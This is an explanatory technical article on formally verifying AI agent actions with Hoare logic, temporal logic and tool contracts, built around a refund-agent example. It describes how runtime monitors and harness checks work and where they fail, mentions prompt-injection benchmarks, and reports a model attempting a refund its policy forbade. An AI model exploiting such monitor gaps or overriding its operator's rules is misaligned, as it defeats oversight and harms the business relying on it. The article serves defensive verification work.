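# Formal verification of AI agent actions with Hoare logic, probabilistic relational Hoare logic and linear temporal logic

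## Agents, traces and what a proof about them says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to show that a system meets a precise written specification. Engineers have long applied it to software in which mistakes can have serious consequences, such as operating-system kernels and compilers. More recently, researchers have begun to apply it to AI agents. An agent is a program in which a learned model, most often a large language model, repeatedly chooses actions that other software carries out. Agents book flights, edit code and issue refunds, and some of their actions can't be undone.

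Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare published in 1969, describes what is true before and after a piece of code runs. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli applied to programs in 1977, describes the order of events over a whole run. Probabilistic relational Hoare logic (pRHL), which Gilles Barthe and colleagues introduced in 2009 for proofs about cryptography, compares two programs that make random choices. All three are older than today's language models, and researchers who use them on agents mostly reason about what passes between the model and the rest of the world rather than what happens inside the neural network.

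### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model replies with text. If the text requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user. A single user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each prompt normally contains the entire previous prompt, so the model's next choice can depend on anything that has happened so far.

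*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the same loop to five rules. *Infer* sends the prompt to the model. *Invoke* extracts the tool call from the reply, *Execute* runs it, and *Feedback* adds the output to the prompt. *Terminate* ends the session when the reply contains no call. Only *Execute* changes the tools' data, so no money moves until the harness executes a call, whatever text the model produces.

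This makes it possible to describe a run without describing the model. A *state* is the set of facts about the agent's surroundings that a rule may refer to. An *action* is one effect the agent requests, such as a tool call with its arguments. A run then has the form

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{a_1} s_1 \xrightarrow{a_2} s_2 \cdots \xrightarrow{a_n} s_n$$

and the recorded sequence of its states and actions is a *trace*. Computer scientists call a structure of this kind a transition system. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define an agent session in just this way. Their state holds the history of events, a store of facts carried forward (the caller's identity, for instance) and a set of running counters.

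The tools determine how each action changes the state, and the model determines which action comes next. Language models sample their output at random, so the same prompt can lead to different calls. *ProbGuard* (2025), a system that forecasts violations, treats the agent as following an "implicit stochastic policy". Given the history *h*, each possible action *a* has some probability π(*a* | *h*). The policy is implicit in the model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody has a formula for it that a proof could use. Kamath and colleagues point out that companies selling access to closed models do not even expose the full set of probabilities for the next token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. The history also includes whatever customers type, and nobody has a probability distribution for that either.

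One way around the problem is to treat every action as possible. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) leaves out the model's internal state and relies on only one fact about the harness, that it can intercept every tool call before the call reaches an outside system. A proof built on that fact covers whatever the model does, even after an attacker's text has hijacked it. But the proof fails if the surrounding software would let a bad action through, even if the model would never choose that action in practice.

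### A refund agent

For example, a customer-service agent for an online shop might have three tools: `find_user(email)` returns a customer's identity, `get_order(order)` returns the order's owner, the price paid and the amount refunded so far, and `refund(order, amount)` sends money back. A customer called Ana has paid 100 dollars for order A1, and the shop has already refunded 60. The agent must identify the order's owner before it refunds anything. Total refunds may not exceed the payment, so the agent can refund at most 40 dollars more.

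Here is a trace that obeys both rules:

| Step | Action | Result | Refunded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | 60 |
| 1 | `find_user("ana@example.com")` | user 7 | 60 |
| 2 | `get_order(A1)` | owner: user 7; paid: 100; refunded: 60 | 60 |
| 3 | `refund(A1, 40)` | done | 100 |

If Ana writes "please refund my order" and the model takes the order's price as the refund amount, it requests `refund(A1, 100)`, and the shop has paid back a total of 160 dollars on a 100-dollar order. Putting the rules in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow them. Kamath and colleagues ran agents on a very similar retail task, in which a simulated customer insists on a refund to a PayPal account although the shop's policy allows only the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when they ran the test in 2025, attempted the refund even though the policy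 was in its instructions.

The rules that can be checked depend on what the trace records. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking tool-using agents, each entry holds the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the sequence. That is enough to check the rule about identifying the owner. It may not be enough to check the limit on refunds, because a human clerk may have sent Ana the 60 dollars last week, and today's session would include that payment only if the agent looked up the order. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) adds the state of the environment after each completed call. Kamath and colleagues get the same information by reading the relevant values from the tools' own data just before each call.

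### Testing, proof and monitoring

Testing means running the agent and looking at what happens. If the shop simulates 1,000 independent conversations and sees no excessive refunds, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, since a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one. Over a million conversations, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 excessive refunds. The estimate also holds only for customers who resemble the simulated ones, so it does not cover people who set out to defraud the shop.

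A proof before deployment covers every run of the object it is about, so the choice of object matters. For the refund agent, the natural object is the code around the model. Suppose the harness refuses any refund of *x* dollars unless refunded + *x* ≤ paid. The total refunded starts at 60, below the 100 paid. A refused call doesn't change the total, and an allowed call leaves it at 100 or less because the harness checks this first. So the total never exceeds 100, after any number of calls and with any model in the loop, which no amount of testing could establish.

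A proof can also be about a plan that the model writes before it acts. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its plan in a small programming language, and Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules. However, the model may depart from the plan when carrying it out. On 50 airline-service tasks, agents running on GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with unverified plans and 10 with verified ones. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 27 and 24. Violations fell to zero for both models only in the full system, which also checks every call at run time.

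Software that does this last job is a *runtime monitor*, which compares each proposed action with the specification and can block it. A monitor does not need to predict the model, because it acts only after the model has proposed an action. But it can judge only by what has happened so far, so it can stop a refund that no identification preceded but cannot make the agent send Ana a confirmation afterwards. He and colleagues met this limit in a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing to it. A guardrail that judges one call at a time can block a write but cannot cause the later read, whereas their verifier can require every path to completion in the plan to include that read. A plan also helps when the monitor blocks an action, because the agent can follow another route instead of stopping halfway through the task.

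He and colleagues count violations against the same formulas that their monitor enforces, so a working monitor has to score zero. That score is good evidence that the monitor was implemented correctly, but much weaker evidence that the formulas match the airline's policy. The team corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

A monitor also cannot check anything the trace leaves out. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) used an existing monitor to replay recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted text meant to hijack them. The paper's rules required an approval before any risky action, but the recordings contained no approvals, so every risky action counted as a violation. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues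 concede that a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts. The shop's log would have the same flaw if it recorded the call to `find_user` but not which user was returned.

Replay like this uses a formal rule to grade behaviour after the event, too late to prevent harm. Xiao and colleagues compile each rule into one checker that can both grade past behaviour and block actions live. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and counts 15 that check before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards. Most of the 15 need a finite workflow laid out in advance, which limits their use for agents that decide their next step as they go.

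### Specification, soundness and trusted base

A *specification* is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Writing one requires choices that English leaves open. "Refunds may not exceed the payment" could mean that each refund must be at most 100 dollars, which would allow a further refund of 100 to Ana. It could also mean that refunded ≤ paid in every state of every trace, which would require the harness to refuse that refund. The shop means the second, but a proof of the weaker first reading would succeed just as easily.

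A proof is worth having only if its rules are *sound*. *Hoare Logic and Variations* (Kfoury, 2018) defines a set of proof rules as sound if every formula the rules can derive is true. The rules are *complete* if they can derive every true formula. An incomplete method can still be useful, but a failed proof then does not show that the system is faulty.

Monitors can be sound too. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace so far complies with the specification, it will still comply after any call their system allows. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data between the check and the call's execution. A shop can easily break this assumption. Suppose the harness approves a 40 dollar refund when 60 dollars have already been refunded. If a clerk refunds another 40 by hand before the agent's call executes, the total reaches 140 dollars and exceeds the limit, even though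 the proof is correct.

A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the deployed system. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known machine-checked proofs. Its trusted base, which its developers publish in *What the Proofs Assume*, includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as advertised, and attached devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. For the refund agent, the list would include a `refund` tool that pays exactly the amount in its argument, up-to-date order records, a `find_user` that does not return the wrong person, and a payment system that cannot be reached without passing the check. That last condition is easy to get wrong. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and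 that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

A blog post of April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, shows where faults can remain after a program has been proved correct. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression library and proved, in the proof language Lean, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The blogger had another AI agent attack the library with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs. In 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they found one in the Lean runtime, the low-level code that every Lean program depends on and every Lean proof assumes is correct. They also found a crash in the part of the library that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about.

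Users may also expect behaviour that no proved property covers, as the seL4 project says of its own kernel. The shop's two rules, for example, don't specify where the money must go, so an agent could identify Ana, refund exactly 40 dollars to a stranger's card and still satisfy both.

### Three questions about one agent

| Logic | What it describes | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
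| Hoare logic | one action | If the shop has refunded 60 of 100 dollars and the agent now refunds *x*, is the total still at most 100? |
| pRHL | two runs | If two runs differ only in another customer's address, does Ana see the same replies with the same probabilities? |
| LTL | a whole trace | Does the agent identify the owner before every refund? |

A single refund doesn't show what happened before it, unless the state records that the agent identified the owner. The question about addresses is harder because it can't be answered from any single trace. A reply to Ana that mentions Elm Street is harmless if the agent would have written the same thing whatever the other customer's address was. Checking this requires a comparison with a run in which that address was different. Because the model's replies are random, the comparison has to be between the probabilities of replies rather than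 between two particular replies.

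## How Hoare logic specifies a single action

The basic formula of Hoare logic is the *Hoare triple*

$$\{P\}\; c\; \{Q\}$$

where *c* is a command, either one action or a longer program, and *P* and *Q* are conditions on the state. *P* is the *precondition* and *Q* is the *postcondition*. The triple is true if, whenever *c* starts in a state that satisfies *P* and then finishes, the final state satisfies *Q*. Take Ana's order, and write refund(40) for a refund of 40 dollars on it. The triple {refunded = 60} refund(40) {refunded = 100} is true, and {refunded = 60} refund(50) {refunded = 100} is false.

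*Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers attach "definite assertions" to a program so that a checker could verify them one by one. Robert Floyd turned this into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967. In 1969, Hoare adapted the method to ordinary program text, so a proof could follow the structure of the program.

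### Partial and total correctness

The triple can hold even if the command never finishes. Gordon (2016), in *Background reading on Hoare Logic*, calls this *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* also requires the command to finish whenever it starts in a state satisfying *P*.

Under partial correctness, a program that runs forever satisfies every postcondition, including false ones. A `refund` tool that paid Ana 1,000 dollars and then hung would satisfy "refunded ≤ paid", because there is no final state to check. A shop that relies on a triple about `refund` therefore also needs reason to believe that the tool returns.

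### The rules

A proof in Hoare logic builds a triple for a whole program from triples for its parts. In the table, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", ⇒ means "implies", and *Q*[*E*/*v*] is the condition *Q* with the expression *E* written in place of the variable *v*.

| Rule | Form | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | {Q[E/v]} v := E {Q} | For Q to hold afterwards, Q must hold beforehand with the new value written in. |
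| Sequence | From {P} c₁ {R} and {R} c₂ {Q}, infer {P} c₁; c₂ {Q} | The first command must leave things as the second needs them. |
| Conditional | From {P ∧ B} c₁ {Q} and {P ∧ ¬B} c₂ {Q}, infer {P} if B then c₁ else c₂ {Q} | Both branches must reach Q, and each may use the result of the test. |
| Free choice | From {P} c₁ {Q} and {P} c₂ {Q}, infer {P} c₁ or c₂ {Q} | If either branch might run, both must reach Q. |
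| Consequence | From P ⇒ P′, {P′} c {Q′} and Q′ ⇒ Q, infer {P} c {Q} | It is always safe to assume more beforehand or to conclude less afterwards. |
| Loop | From {I ∧ B} c {I}, infer {I} while B do c {I ∧ ¬B} | If one pass preserves I, so does any number of passes, and the test is false at the end. |

Hoare's 1969 paper had all of these except the rules for conditionals and free choice, which came later.

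The assignment rule starts with the condition wanted after an assignment and derives the condition needed before it, an order that Gordon notes many people find backwards. Suppose refund(*x*) only adds *x* to a stored total, so it amounts to the assignment refunded := refunded + *x*. The shop wants refunded ≤ paid afterwards. Replacing refunded with refunded + *x* gives refunded + *x* ≤ paid, which must hold before the refund. Gordon shows that one plausible forward version of the rule would prove that a variable equal to 0 is still 0 after the program sets it to 1.

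The loop rule is harder to apply because someone has to come up with the condition *I*, the loop's *invariant*. Hoare's example, which Apt and Olderog reproduce line by line, divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. The program sets *r* to *x* and *q* to 0. While *y* ≤ *r*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. When it divides 17 by 5, the pair (*r*, *q*) goes through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). Both numbers change, but *x* = *r* + *y*·*q* stays true throughout. This equation is the invariant, and the proof needs it even though it appears nowhere in the program. When the loop ends, its test is false, so *r* < *y*. Together with the invariant, this means that *q* is the quotient and *r* the remainder.

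If *y* is 0, *r* never shrinks and the loop never ends. The triple is still true, since it covers only runs that finish. A proof of total correctness also needs an integer quantity that falls on every pass and never drops below zero. Here *r* meets both conditions, provided the precondition also requires *x* ≥ 0 and *y* > 0.

The earlier argument that the harness never lets refunds exceed the payment is a proof of this kind, with refunded ≤ paid as the invariant. The conditional rule covers the harness's two branches, paying and refusing, and the loop rule extends the result to any number of requests. The proof is useful even if the conversation never ends, because the step for a single pass shows that the invariant holds after every request.

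### Weakest preconditions and Ana's refund

A triple can be true and still have a needlessly strict precondition. If the harness allowed only refunds of exactly one dollar, and only when at least one dollar remained, the shop would never overpay, but Ana would be annoyed. The *weakest precondition* of a command *c* for a postcondition *Q*, written wp(*c*, *Q*), is true in exactly those states from which *c* can finish only in a state satisfying *Q*. It is the most permissive check that still guarantees *Q*. (Strictly, this version, which ignores runs that never finish, is the weakest *liberal* precondition. For a refund that always finishes the two are the same.)

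For programs without loops, one can calculate it mechanically:

$$
\begin{aligned}
wp(v := E,\; Q) &= Q[E/v]\\
wp(c_1; c_2,\; Q) &= wp(c_1,\; wp(c_2, Q))\\
wp(\text{if } B \text{ then } c_1 \text{ else } c_2,\; Q) &= (B \wedge wp(c_1,Q)) \vee (\neg B \wedge wp(c_2,Q))
\end{aligned}
$$

where ∨ means "or". The triple {*P*} *c* {*Q*} is then true exactly when *P* implies wp(*c*, *Q*). That implication no longer mentions the program at all, so an ordinary theorem prover can take over from there.

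For a refund of *x*, the weakest precondition of refunded ≤ paid is refunded + *x* ≤ paid. On Ana's order this is 60 + *x* ≤ 100, so a refund of 40 passes and a refund of 50 fails.

Now suppose the model requests two refunds of 25 dollars in one reply, and the harness checks both before executing either. Each check finds 60 + 25 = 85 ≤ 100, so both requests pass. But the second refund will start from 85, and the total will reach 110. The calculation for the sequence catches this:

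$$
\begin{aligned}
wp(\text{refund}(25); \text{refund}(25),\; \text{refunded} \le \text{paid}) &= wp(\text{refund}(25),\; \text{refunded} + 25 \le \text{paid})\\
&= \text{refunded} + 25 + 25 \le \text{paid}
\end{aligned}
$$

With 60 dollars already refunded, the last line becomes 110 ≤ 100, which is false. The harness can check the two calls together, as here, or check each call just before executing it, in which case it allows the first and blocks the second. The fault resembles the clerk's refund in the earlier example, except that the agent alone causes it.

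A weakest precondition guarantees only the postcondition it is derived from. For example, refund(−20) passes because 60 − 20 ≤ 100, but it might charge Ana 20 dollars, depending on the payment system. To exclude that, the shop has to require *x* > 0 as well.

### What an action leaves unchanged

The postcondition refunded ≤ paid has another weakness. A `refund` tool could satisfy it by changing the recorded payment to a million dollars. Apt and Olderog give a very small example of the same problem. The triple {true} *S* {*z* = *x* + *y*} looks like a specification of addition, but a program that sets *x*, *y* and *z* all to 0 satisfies it. The remedy is to give names to the starting values and use those names in the postcondition. For a refund, this gives

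$$\{\text{refunded} = r \wedge \text{paid} = p \wedge r + x \le p\}\; \text{refund}(x)\; \{\text{refunded} = r + x \wedge \text{paid} = p\}$$

The tool must now add exactly *x* to the total and leave the payment unchanged. But the state also contains other orders, customers' addresses and a record of whom the agent has identified, and a proof about the agent's next action may depend on any of these. The difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change is the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. Three tools and 1,000 facts could require nearly 3,000 statements, almost all of them about facts that a tool leaves unchanged.

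In a simple programming language, the assignment rule handles this. Substituting for refunded doesn't change a condition that doesn't mention it, so {paid = 100} refunded := refunded + *x* {paid = 100} needs no extra assumption. However, Gordon points out that the rule is valid only if evaluating the right-hand side of an assignment has no side effects. If the evaluation also changed another variable, the rule would prove false triples. External tools often have side effects. A real `refund` tool might also close the order or cancel a delivery, and a reader couldn't tell this from its name or arguments.

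For such actions, someone who knows the tool has to write down what stays the same. A *frame axiom* is a triple {*F*} *a* {*F*}, which means that if the fact *F* holds before action *a*, it still holds afterwards. One axiom scheme can cover many actions, for example "no action except `refund` changes the refunded total". An *effect axiom* specifies what the action changes. Both are assumptions about the tool, so they belong to the trusted base. If the tool's supplier later adds a side effect, proofs that rely on the old frame axioms will still pass the proof checker, but they may no longer describe the shop's system.

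### Proofs about robots and rule-based agents

Researchers were writing Hoare triples for agents long before language models. *A Hoare-Style Proof System for Robot Programs* (Liu, 2002) gives proof rules for Golog, a language for controlling robots. Golog's basic commands are actions in the world, such as moving a block. Programmers combine them into sequences, conditionals, loops and procedures, and can leave some choices open.

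Since moving a block is not an assignment, Liu replaces the assignment rule with axioms derived from a description of the robot's surroundings. For each fact, the description covers every action that can make it true or false. For instance, block *x* is on the table after an action if the action moved it there, or if it was already there and the action did not move it onto another block. This definition yields both effect axioms and frame axioms, such as the frame axiom that moving block *u* onto block *v* leaves *x* on the table if *u* and *x* are different blocks. Liu therefore needs one definition per fact instead of one statement for every pair of fact and action.

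One of Liu's example programs repeatedly moves one block onto another while at least two blocks are on the table. Liu proves in nine lines that if the program starts with at least one block on the table and finishes, exactly one block is on the table at the end. The invariant is "some block is on the table". Each pass begins with at least two blocks there and moves only one, so at least one remains. When the loop ends, fewer than two blocks are on the table, so there is exactly one. The program doesn't specify which block to move, so the proof has to work for every possible move.

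This is again partial correctness, and the program might never finish. If block C sits on A, with B beside them, the program can move C back and forth between A and B forever. Liu's other example, a recursive procedure that takes a tower apart, needs 26 lines.

In *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (2021), Jensen studied an agent written in GOAL, a programming language in which an agent has beliefs, goals and rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The agent must take a red block from room r1 to a drop zone, r0. The proof has five steps, one for each action: go to the room, approach the block, pick it up, go back, and put it down.

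An appendix by Jensen works through the action goTo(r1). At the start, the agent believes that it is in r0, that the red block is in r1 and that it is holding nothing, and its goal is to collect a red block. Afterwards it should believe that it is in r1, with everything else as before. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's rule for goTo(r1) applies in the starting state, so the agent can take the action.
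2. An invariant of the program is that the agent can be in only one place. If it believes it is in r0, it is therefore not in r1, and the consequence rule allows Jensen to use this extra fact.
3. Jensen splits the triple into three simpler ones. An effect axiom covers the change of room. A frame axiom covers the empty hands, because only picking up and putting down change what the agent holds. Another frame axiom covers the goal and the block's recorded colour and location, which only putting down can change.
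4. Every other action must either leave the starting condition true or bring about the desired one. The agent's rule for goTo(r0), for example, applies only when the agent is holding a block somewhere else. It can't apply here, and an action that can't happen changes nothing.

Jensen derived the effect axioms from the program code, using a method that is not yet fully automatic, and wrote the frame axioms by hand. The proof assumes that there is only one agent, that actions are instantaneous and always have the same outcome, and that the agent knows everything relevant at the start. In the real simulation, an agent can't see a block until it enters the block's room, so Jensen wrote the block's location into the agent's initial beliefs. The proof establishes that the agent will come to *believe* it has collected the block. That belief could be false if somebody else had taken the block in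 the meantime, and the proof gives no guarantee against this.

In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022), Jensen rebuilt the method in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The general framework takes about 2,400 lines, and a simplified version of the block-fetching agent, with five actions, takes about 1,100 more. Jensen also showed that the axioms for the agent's actions do not contradict one another, since contradictory axioms could be used to prove anything.

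Jensen also adds a small temporal logic for statements such as "the agent eventually collects the block", and proves that certain such statements reduce to triples. The agent will get from one condition to the next if every action either preserves the current condition or reaches the next one, and at least one action is sure to reach it. This assumes that every action keeps getting a turn. The framework handles only one agent, and its logic has no variables, so each fact about each room or block needs its own symbol.

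If a trained model replaces the GOAL rules, the effect and frame axioms still hold, because goTo(r1) takes the agent to r1 no matter what chose the action. However, steps 1 and 4 of the argument depend on the agent's written rules, which Jensen designed so that only one action is possible at each stage. A trained model has no such rules and might enter a third room or never go to r1, so the proof that it fetches the block fails.

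One can still prove any triple that holds for every action the harness permits. The shop can therefore prove that its agent never refunds too much, but not that Ana gets her 40 dollars.

### Undecidability, completeness and invariants

No algorithm can decide for every triple whether it is true. Gordon's argument uses the triple {true} *c* {false}, which is true exactly when *c* never finishes. An algorithm that could decide every triple would therefore also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

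No mechanical set of rules can prove every true triple either. Kfoury shows this with `skip`, the command that does nothing. The triple {true} skip {*Q*} is true exactly when *Q* is true in every state, so a system that proved all true triples would also prove all truths of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel showed is impossible. The incompleteness comes from the consequence rule, which requires proofs of implications such as *P* ⇒ *P*′ that don't involve programs.

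In the 1970s, Stephen Cook separated the two problems by assuming an oracle that decides whether any statement of arithmetic is true. With this oracle, Hoare's rules can prove every true triple about the simple programs described here, as long as the language of conditions can express the weakest preconditions. This property, called *relative completeness*, means that no rule is missing.

The proviso about language matters in practice. Liu describes a program that builds a tower of even height and leaves at most one block out of it. The program ends with a single block on the table only if the number of blocks is even. The language Liu uses for blocks cannot express "an even number of blocks", so the weakest precondition exists but cannot be written in that language. Gordon adds that even relative completeness is impossible for some features of real programming languages.

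None of this is much of an obstacle for the refund limit, which involves only sums and comparisons of whole numbers of cents. Algorithms can always decide whether statements of that kind are true. Finding invariants is a bigger problem in practice.

Suppose the harness keeps a separate counter, remaining, which starts at 40. It allows a refund if *x* ≤ remaining, then adds *x* to refunded and subtracts it from remaining. This program is correct, but the invariant refunded ≤ paid is too weak to prove it. The loop rule covers every state that satisfies the invariant, including one the program never reaches, where refunded is 100, paid is 100 and remaining is 40. From that state, the harness would allow another 40 dollars in refunds. The proof works with the stronger invariant that refunded + remaining = paid and remaining ≥ 0. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program, so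 a person or a tool has to propose one and then use the rules to check whether it holds.

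## Contracts on tool calls and proofs about the software around the model

Developers can apply Hoare triples to an agent in two ways, even though the model inside it has no written rules to reason about. The harness can check a tool's precondition and postcondition each time the model requests a call, or developers can prove before deployment that the harness keeps its invariants whatever the model requests.

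### Checking contracts at run time

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give every tool *t* a *contract* {*P*} *t* {*Q*}. Their system, ToolGate, keeps a typed symbolic state, which is a list of entries that each hold a name, a value and a type. For the refund agent, the state might start with Ana's email address and the order number A1. *P* is a test on this state, and *Q* is a test on the state together with the tool's result. A tool call goes through five steps:

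1. The model writes a marker that opens a tool call and describes what it needs.
2. A search over the tools' descriptions finds the ten best matches, and a small second model scores them.
3. ToolGate removes every candidate whose precondition is false in the current state.
4. It picks one of the remaining tools and runs it.
5. It tests the result against *Q* and checks that the result is well formed. If both checks succeed, ToolGate adds the result to the state and shows it to the model. Otherwise it discards the result and leaves the state alone.

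Steps 3 and 4 amount to the formula

$$p^*(t) = \frac{p_{\text{rank}}(t)\cdot \mathbf{1}[S \models P_t]}{\sum_{t'} p_{\text{rank}}(t')\cdot \mathbf{1}[S \models P_{t'}]}$$

where *p*_rank is the score from step 2, and the term in bold is 1 if the precondition holds in state *S* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the scores are 0.5 for `refund`, 0.3 for `get_order` and 0.2 for `find_user`, and `refund` requires an identified owner that the state doesn't yet contain. Then `refund` drops out, and dividing by the remaining 0.5 gives `get_order` a probability of 0.6 and `find_user` 0.4. (The paper's pseudocode is simpler, and tries the admissible tools in ranked order.)

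In both the definition and the pseudocode, *P* depends only on the state, and ToolGate checks *P* before filling in the tool's arguments. Taken literally, this rules out the precondition the shop most needs, refunded + *x* ≤ paid, because *x* is an argument. The implementation must also check some arguments, since Liu and colleagues report that preconditions caught many made-up file IDs.

The ToolGate paper reports tests on ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 real web services, and on three parts of MCP-Universe, whose tasks use live servers for maps, code repositories and financial data. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed with GPT-5.2, the highest-scoring of the four models tested. ReACT is a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, and ToolChain\* searches over possible sequences of calls.

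| Method | ToolBench G1 | ToolBench G2 | ToolBench G3 | Maps | Repositories | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT | 63.5 | 65.0 | 58.3 | 18.9 | 24.2 | 65.0 |
| ToolChain\* | 82.8 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 30.0 | 39.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolGate | 85.5 | 93.0 | 91.8 | 35.5 | 45.5 | 90.0 |
| ToolGate, no preconditions | 81.2 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 31.0 | 41.5 | 85.0 |
| ToolGate, no postconditions | 75.5 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 79.6 |
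| ToolGate, neither | 69.2 | 74.5 | 62.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 66.5 |

The lead over ToolChain\* is small, at two of the 33 repository tasks and two of the 40 finance tasks in MCP-Universe. The contracts have a much larger effect. Without them, the average over the three MCP-Universe columns falls from 57.0% to 37.6%, and removing only the postconditions causes most of that drop.

On MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls, 17.6% for failing preconditions and 11.8% for failing postconditions. In more than half of the postcondition failures, the tool reported success but returned nothing. An agent that mistakes an empty result for progress can waste many further steps.

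These figures all measure completed tasks rather than harm prevented, so a blocked call improves the score only if it helps the agent finish. They are good evidence that contracts make agents more effective, but little evidence about whether a contract would stop an excessive refund.

### A test after the event

Unlike the postcondition of a proved triple, ToolGate's *Q* is only a test that runs after the tool has finished, and nothing is proved about the tool itself. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first service returns 72 degrees and sunny, and ToolGate rejects the answer because the contract also requires a humidity field. A second service returns the same weather with a humidity of 65, and ToolGate accepts it. The contract checks only that the fields are present and have the right types, so it would also accept a false weather report. Other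 postconditions check that a result is consistent with the existing state, but not that it is true.

Liu and colleagues sketch a soundness theorem that every run is safe if all contracts are sound and the initial state is good. However, they call a step safe if the postcondition holds and ToolGate updates the state accordingly whenever a result passes the postcondition test. That condition is true almost by definition. The state is also the agent's own record, which may differ from the shop's accounts.

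The difference matters most for tools that change something, because discarding a bad result undoes the damage for a search engine but not for a payment. Suppose the agent calls `refund(A1, 40)`, the payment goes through, and the reply lacks a confirmation number that the contract requires. ToolGate rejects the result, so its state still records only 60 dollars in refunds. It then tries the next suitable tool. If that tool issues store credit, Ana receives the 40 dollars twice.

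*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) avoids this with a quota for each permission, such as one refund on order A1. A checker written in Lean deducts from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the call fails. If the payment service times out, the agent can't try again, so Ana may have to wait for a clerk, but the shop won't pay twice. The guarantee assumes that the harness handles one call at a time, tools have only the effects they declare, and all relevant effects pass through the checker. It also relies on unverified Python code that translates each call for the checker.

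When permissions have quotas, widening one can block calls that used to work. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once, its second lets it delete file A once, and the checker always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and deleting B then fails because the remaining permission covers only A. The agent can now also delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues prove conditions under which an edit preserves every sequence of calls that the old permissions allowed. They wrote 51 test edits, and their checks certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the other 30. An edit can pass these checks and still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota for sending a confidential report's summary breaks no existing workflow, but it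 lets the agent send the summary twice.

### Contracts for a whole workflow

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts contracts on the steps of a written workflow, such as finding a bug, writing a fix and testing it. Before the agent runs, Lean checks that earlier steps establish each step's precondition, much as Hoare's sequence rule requires. In one workflow, the check found that the testing step would never receive the evidence it needed from the step that wrote the fix, because the workflow ran every step without the conversation history.

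The check assumes that if a step's precondition holds, the model *can* produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. Wang and colleagues call this assumption *LLMExec*. A Hoare triple is stronger, because it requires *every* result to satisfy the postcondition. A workflow that passes the check could therefore succeed if the model did each step well. After a run, Lean4Agent searches the trace for any step the model did not do well. Lean and Python code test the conditions that code can decide, and another language model judges the rest.

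To test whether the check is useful, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows and contracts for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they picked three workflows that passed the check and three that failed, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard software bugs from SWE-Bench-Verified, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the scores were 36.6% and 27.5%. With GPT-5.2 alone, the scores were 62.7% and 50.0% on the bugs, and 32.0% and 20.3% on the papers. With only three workflows in each group, some of the gap could come from other differences between the workflows.

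The team also inspected all 1,460 conditions in the tested workflows by hand and found 36 that the model had specified wrongly, nearly all of them too permissive. Correcting them didn't change the verdict on any workflow. A follow-up, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), turns the same kind of conditions into rewards for training agents, and again uses a language model to evaluate the ones that code can't. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives "contains PII" (personally identifiable information) as an example of a condition that only a fallible judge can evaluate, so a contract with such a condition can be no more reliable than the judge.

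### Certificates that carry a proof

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) replaces the log entry recording that a run-time check passed with a certificate that an outsider can verify. The certificate for an action contains the action, its arguments and the states before and after. It also contains Lean proofs that the precondition and postcondition held and that executing the action leads from the first state to the second. The certificates for a whole run form a chain in which each certificate's final state is the next one's initial state.

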